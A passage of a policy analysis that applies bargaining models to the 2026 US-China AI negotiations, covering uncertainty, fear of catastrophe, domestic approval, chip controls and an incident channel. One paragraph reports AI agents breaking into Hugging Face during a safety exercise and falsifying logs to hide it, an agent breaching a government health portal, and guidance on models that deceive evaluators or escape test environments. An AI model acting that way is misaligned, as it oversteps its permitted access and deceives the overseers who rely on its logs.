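Talks need not fail when both states are equally uncertain about the follower's strength. Suppose that neither knows whether the follower's chance is 0.4 or 0.6, and that both think it is 70 percent likely to be 0.4. The follower then expects 36.8 from a conflict and accepts any offer above that. It has no private information to bluff about, so the two states reach a deal. The leader can keep almost 63.2, compared with an average of 57.2 when only the follower knew its strength.

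Shared ignorance can also make a deal work as insurance against turning out to be the weaker side. If the two chances are equally likely, both states expect 40 from a conflict, so both gain by agreeing on 50 each. If they later learn that the chance is 0.4, the leader can get 48 by fighting, and if it is 0.6, the follower can. In either case, neither state has a reason to abandon a deal that gives it 50.

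This works only if the two possible chances of winning are at most 25 percentage points apart, the same threshold as in Powell's condition for a patient leader. If the chances were 0.3 and 0.7, whichever side turned out stronger could get 56 by fighting, and no fixed division could satisfy both states in both cases. With a gap wider than 25 points, the terms would have to adjust to the news, which brings back the problem of measuring strength.

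Insurance is worth more to governments that dislike risk. In the example with even odds, a conflict gives each side an equal chance of 80 or nothing. If a government values outcomes by their square root, so that 80 counts only twice as much as 20, it values this gamble the same as a guaranteed 20. Two such governments would prefer any deal that gave the follower between 20 and 80 to a conflict, while risk-neutral ones would accept only shares between 40 and 60. Once they know who would win, a deal no longer has any value as insurance.

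The case for insurance rests more on this arithmetic than on evidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which no state knows any state's capabilities, even its own, is always at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own. States that can't tell whether they are ahead don't know whether cutting corners would help them. But the states in this model can't sign a deal, and Emery-Xu and colleagues regard complete ignorance as an extreme case, since a real state usually has some idea of how to build the technology.

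The United States and China are probably somewhere between shared ignorance and private knowledge. Neither knows how much military advantage the next generation of AI would bring, but each knows things about its own chips, unreleased models and security that the other doesn't. Secret military trials would tell each government some of what neither knows now, so they have a reason to negotiate before either has the results. They can hardly stop testing, since they need tests to discover dangerous capabilities, but they could run some tests jointly. Both would then learn the results at the same time, and neither could bluff about them. However, if the results showed that the two were almost level in a decisive race, both would be tempted to cut corners until a limit took effect.

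## Payoffs that change during talks: the United States and China in 2026

Most of the models so far fix what each state would get without a deal, or let only relative strength change. In real talks, governments may also change their minds about how dangerous the race is and how much its winner would gain. Domestic support for a limit can grow or shrink, and each side can act outside the talks to improve its position. There were signs of all four in 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November and discussed AI each time.

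### Fear of catastrophe and the size of the prize

In the worked example, both states think a conflict would destroy 20 percent of the stake. Suppose an AI accident convinces one or both that a conflict would destroy 40 percent.

| Who expects 40% destruction | Leader expects | Follower expects | Leader's share in deals that both prefer | Leader's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 | 58 |
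| Both | 36 | 24 | 36 to 76 | 56 |
| Only the leader | 36 | 32 | 36 to 68 | 52 |
| Only the follower | 48 | 24 | 48 to 76 | 62 |

Greater fear on either side widens the range of possible deals. But if each side knows what the other believes, a state gets worse terms when only it becomes more afraid. A government that has seen something frightening in its own laboratories therefore has a reason to keep quiet about it. If both become more afraid together, the terms hardly change and the surplus doubles from 20 to 40. This is an argument for shared safety tests, which would show both governments the same danger at the same time.

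Some alarming evidence was public in 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Indian Express reports that TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued guidance on models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves.

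It is less clear that either president changed his mind. VOA reported that at the November summit Trump called AI "almost completely good" but added that it had some bad elements and needed watching.

A larger prize makes a deal harder to reach if the damage from a conflict stays the same. If the stake in the example doubles to 200 while a conflict still destroys 20, both sides prefer a deal only when the leader's share is between 54 and 64 percent, instead of between 48 and 68. The deal is also less stable. By Powell's condition, a very patient leader would now prefer to act if the follower's chance of prevailing were about to rise by just over 11 percentage points, compared with 25 before. A limit that gave up 15 percent of the benefits of AI would sacrifice 30, which is more than the whole surplus. This reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe that leaves nothing to divide, because the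 damage would then grow with the prize.

Trump's public remarks emphasise AI's economic value. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He is objecting to the cost of a limit, and that objection gets stronger as AI becomes more profitable.

### Winning approval at home

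In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each must also win over the people at home who can block a deal, such as legislators, ministries, the armed forces and companies. He called the deals that would be approved at home a side's win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

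Suppose that, out of 100 US senators, 40 would approve any deal worth at least 50 to the United States, another 20 would insist on 58, and the rest on 65. A deal worth 58, which is what Nash's rule gives the United States as the leader, would get 60 votes, enough for an agreement that needs a simple majority but not for a treaty, which needs two thirds. A treaty would have to be worth 65, leaving China 35. China might still accept this, since it expects only 32 from a race. But if its leaders could not defend anything below 38 to colleagues, a treaty would be impossible, while the simpler agreement could still pass because it would leave China 42.

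A demanding legislature can help a president get better terms, unless its demands prevent a deal. Putnam took this idea from Schelling. By the same logic, a government that faces fewer constraints at home has a weaker excuse for refusing concessions, which may put Beijing at a slight disadvantage. However, Chinese leaders also have to satisfy domestic interests that outsiders can't easily see.

Putnam distinguished between a government that breaks its word because it gains by doing so and one that can't get its deal approved. The models of cheating cover the first problem. SALT II is an example of the second. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it.

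Domestic politics can also make a deal possible. Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, a faction in government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but it needed foreign pressure to get the policy adopted. An AI limit could come about in a similar way if officials in both capitals already wanted to slow down.

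In a recent book on arms control between adversaries, Jane Vaynman argues that domestic political change can open the way to agreements by making a rival's intentions less certain. The race models suggest one possible reason. With a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, a state's payoff is 20 from a race and 50 from joint restraint. Suppose it can try a limit with good inspections and, if its rival cheats, return to the race having lost only 5. The trial is worthwhile if the chance that the rival will comply is greater than one in seven. A government that is sure its rival will cheat would not try the limit, but a change of leadership on the other side may raise its estimate above one in seven, even if it still expects cheating. The INF Treaty, which the superpowers signed less than three years after Gorbachev took power, fits this pattern.

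The American midterm elections in November 2026 were a smaller change. The Democrats won clearly, and one of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But in VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Yun Sun of the Stimson Center doubts that Beijing will change its assessment of the United States much. She expects hearings and investigations to create more uncertainty for Beijing, within limits. 聯合新聞網's *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸* reports that Qiu Wenxing, China's second-ranking diplomat in Washington, said on 3 December that his embassy would explain to newly elected members of both parties why the two countries should get along.

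Congress may also narrow the American win-set. UA.News' *《南华早报》：中国将与美国国会两党接触* lists measures that lawmakers planned to put in the annual defence bill in December. These would strengthen congressional oversight of chip export licences, track licensed chips, close the loophole that gives Chinese users access to restricted chips through cloud services, and coordinate with allies to limit chipmaking equipment. Such laws would make it harder for a president to offer China chips in return for a limit.

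### From Beijing to Washington, May to September

The 2026 talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*.

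An earlier round in Geneva in May 2024 had gone badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes mismatched delegations, with the United States sending technical experts while China's side included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw AI talks mainly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

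This time, both governments put economic officials in charge: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Expectations were modest. In July, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

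The delegations met in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. The United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of certain AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent called the talks "very successful". Xinhua, China's state news agency, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, and presented them as part of consultations on the economy and trade (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

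Xi then spent three days in Washington. On 26 September both governments announced the incident channel and a further AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as Wu reported. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

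Neither government reported any discussion of a capability limit, and Trump publicly ruled one out the same day. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He also refused to share technology, saying that a country in the lead doesn't open up to its rival. He said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two years. Estimates from ChinaTalk, 80,000 Hours and Freedom Frequency are shorter, ranging from six to nine months.

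Such optimism alone can prevent a deal. Suppose the follower thinks the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning, as in the worked example, but the leader thinks its chance is 80 percent. The leader then wants at least 64 and the follower at least 32, which leaves only 4 to share. If the leader puts its chance above 85 percent, no division satisfies both.

### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

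On 10 November Bessent said that in the next dialogue he wanted the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, discuss how to preserve human control, and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. He did not say whether the channel agreed in September was already working. The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that conversations had taken place "at a technical level" but that he had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

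Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement both as requiring humans to always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as requiring that no major military operation start without human involvement. The first version would cover almost everything an armed force does with AI, while the second would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a human had approved the operation.

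The Chinese account is even more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which also gives Bessent's account, cites a Xinhua report that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The passage doesn't mention military decisions. Without a joint text, it is hard to know whether the two presidents agreed to the same thing. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

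The two governments had also differed in September over what to call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and it named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it respected the American wording, as Mint reported, but it neither confirmed the agreement nor adopted the term. The wording could matter in a treaty because Trump's use of the term includes today's systems, which a limit on superintelligence in the usual sense would not cover.

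It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, said that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. The Shenzhen summit doesn't seem to have counted as the dialogue, since on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. By 5 December neither government appeared to have published a result. In a speech in Washington on 3 December, Qiu included AI safety among the subjects on which the two countries should coordinate more closely, but reports of the speech mention no new agreement. The presidents planned to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

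China has also been less open than the United States about what it wants from the talks. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, notes that China has not set out a clear public agenda and has left Washington to propose many of the topics. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman says that China is willing to keep talking to the United States but wants the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance. This general position does not show what limit, if any, Beijing would accept.

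### The companies' proposal to slow down

The most detailed proposal for restraint in 2026 came from American companies. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives argued that developers may need to limit the pace of frontier AI development if capabilities improve faster than safeguards. Amodei's plan would place independent evaluators in the laboratories and set checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. It is addressed to American companies and has no legal force.

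Amodei combined the proposed slowdown with measures to protect the American lead. The United States would block chip sales to China, restrict unauthorised distillation and prevent the theft of model weights. In Putnam's terms, this could enlarge the domestic coalition for slowing down, because people who fear China more than AI would have less reason to object. But these measures make the plan less attractive to Beijing. In the worked example, the follower's payoff is 40 from a freeze at current levels and 32 from a race. If the freeze came with new chip restrictions that reduced the follower's payoff by more than 8, it would prefer to race. It might still sign if it expected the same restrictions without a deal, since they would also lower its payoff from racing.

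The comparison with Bonn also fails here. The Americans who wanted higher oil prices in 1978 wanted exactly what the Europeans were demanding, but the executives who want to slow down AI would make the race safer for Beijing while denying it the chips it wants.

On 14 September China's Foreign Ministry responded to the calls for a slowdown and to Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. It said that spreading threat narratives and engaging in vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. In an interview with The Indian Express, the China analyst Poe Zhao read this as a reply to Amodei's framing rather than a position on any particular method of pacing. He expects Beijing to judge pacing plans by their effect on competition as well as on safety.

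China's rules would also make Amodei's plan hard to copy. Most of its binding duties fall on companies that offer an AI service to the Chinese public. These include security assessments before launch and labelling AI-generated content afterwards. Regulators can look back at how a company trained its model, but TC260's advice to check safety during training is only guidance. A company that publishes a model's weights may not count as offering a service. China would therefore need new rules before it could enforce a limit that applied during training.

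China's regulatory system and its position in the race affect each other, so Zhao does not try to separate their influence. As the follower, China would give up its chance of catching up if everyone stopped today. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this makes a follower harder to persuade than a leader, who expects to win anyway and has room to be careful. The American government has not behaved like that leader, since Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down. The argument that a lead leaves room for caution has come mainly from the companies.

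The companies face financial pressure both to speed up and to slow down. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have gone public, and a third, Moonshot, has reportedly taken steps to do so. Investors who want growth push companies to release models faster, but a company that can't afford enough computing power may have to postpone training. Zhao concludes that financial pressure alone can't explain the calls for pacing.

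### Chips outside the talks

While diplomats discussed incident channels, the US Commerce Department moved on 16 November to tighten chip controls by restricting China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen. It covers certain data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other restricted countries. Some operators that already provide such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

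The rule seems to matter most for companies that rent chips abroad. Triolo named Moonshot and Alibaba as particularly dependent on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all its overseas computing power, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about every six months. Moonshot is looking into renting computing power in Europe and using Chinese processors, according to Dir.bg's summary of Reuters reporting, *Китайският изкуствен интелект забавя ход под натиска на американските санкции*.

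The evidence is weaker for Zhipu. Its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was due in November, and Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule had been in force for only a week, and existing services had months to obtain permission. Operators may have cut off Chinese customers before the rule required it, or Zhipu may have been late for other reasons. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model a quarter of the size that its developers say performs about as well as much larger models.

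OpenAI and Anthropic are adding to the pressure on Chinese developers by trying to stop them from training on the two companies' model outputs, a practice called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these efforts to slow smaller updates first, whereas losing remote computing power would mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

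China can also apply pressure. It has suspended until 27 January 2027 its ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other minerals used in semiconductors and weapons, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. The trade truce expires on 10 January, and Washington has announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Because of these dates and the February deadline for overseas data centres, both governments will have to decide within about six weeks whether to maintain or increase the pressure.

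Both countries are also looking for partners. In July China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, which Chinese commentators took as a sign that Washington wanted talks because it was losing ground, according to Asia Times (2026). In November the United States signed an accord on AI supply chains with nine countries, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

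These moves can cancel out. In the earlier example of sanctions, the leader gained 2 under Nash's rule by hurting the follower more than itself. If the follower answers with equally harmful sanctions, the leader expects 40 from the race and the follower 24, and Nash's rule gives the leader 58 again. Each side loses 8 for every period without a deal and gains nothing in the negotiation. The surplus grows from 20 to 36, so both sides have more reason to settle, but only if they believe the pressure would stop once they signed.

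Chip controls can also change the odds of winning. If the new rule raised the leader's chance of prevailing from 0.6 to 0.65, the leader would expect 52 from a conflict and the follower 28. The surplus would still be 20, and Nash's rule would give the leader 62. A leader that expects more such gains may prefer to wait for them.

The American advantage in chips may not last. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought China was probably many years behind. If Chinese chips improve faster than he expects, the United States will have less leverage from threatening to withhold its chips or offering them in return for signing a limit. Triolo calls 2027 a critical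 year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

None of this was part of Bessent's published plan for the AI dialogue. He described the agreement on military AI and the technological race as very different matters. Keeping chips out of the dialogue probably made it easier to agree on an incident channel, but it also removed the most obvious thing the leading country could offer in return for a limit.

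### Why no limit was on the table

Several models can explain why the two governments did not discuss a capability limit.

| Explanation | What fits it in 2026 | What would be better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The leader sees too little danger to justify a limit | Trump called AI almost completely good and refused to slow down | Internal assessments that put the risk of a race low |
| The leader is holding out for better terms | Washington tightened chip controls during the talks | An American offer to loosen controls in return for a limit |
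| Each side expects the other to cheat | Nobody explained how to monitor the military understanding | Talks on a limit that failed over inspections |
| Domestic groups would block a deal | Congress planned further chip restrictions | A draft that a president accepted but could not get approved |

Trump's statements are the most direct evidence for the first explanation, but a leader holding out for better terms would say the same things. The timing of the chip rule is also ambiguous. Washington may have wanted more leverage in Shenzhen, or the Commerce Department may simply have finished the rule that week. Bessent acknowledged that his department and the Commerce Department had differed over chip restrictions, but he played down the differences.

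Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gives an explanation similar to the models of optimism. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept the current balance. He thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a capability limit, so the models of enforcement hardly apply yet, and no one can say whether either country would break one. The talks do show that two governments in a race can agree on a way to communicate about accidents while increasing the economic pressure on each other.

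### First step or substitute

An incident channel could lead towards a capability limit. Triolo says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to handle the reports. A capability limit would need similar rules, definitions and staff. Regular reports could also convince both governments of the same dangers at the same time.

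A notification agreement has preceded limits before. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and eight months later they signed the SALT I limits. But both agreements came out of the same talks, and limits had been the main subject of those talks from the start. The precedent therefore doesn't show that notification leads to limits when nobody has proposed any.

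The channel could also reduce the demand for a limit by making the race safer. Suppose it cuts the share of the stake that a conflict would destroy from 20 to 15 percent. The leader then expects 51 from the race and the follower 34, and the surplus falls from 20 to 15. A limit that made the two states give up benefits worth 15 would offer them no net gain, although both are better off with the channel than without it. A channel that only made the race look safer would have the same effect on the bargaining without the actual gain in safety.

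How much the two governments would learn from each other's reports depends on what they have to report. Chan expects them to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would include unexpected behaviour during AI research. From reports of unexpected behaviour, each side would learn more about how capable and controllable the other's systems are, which negotiators would need to know to set a limit, but both governments would be more reluctant to make such reports because they reveal this information.
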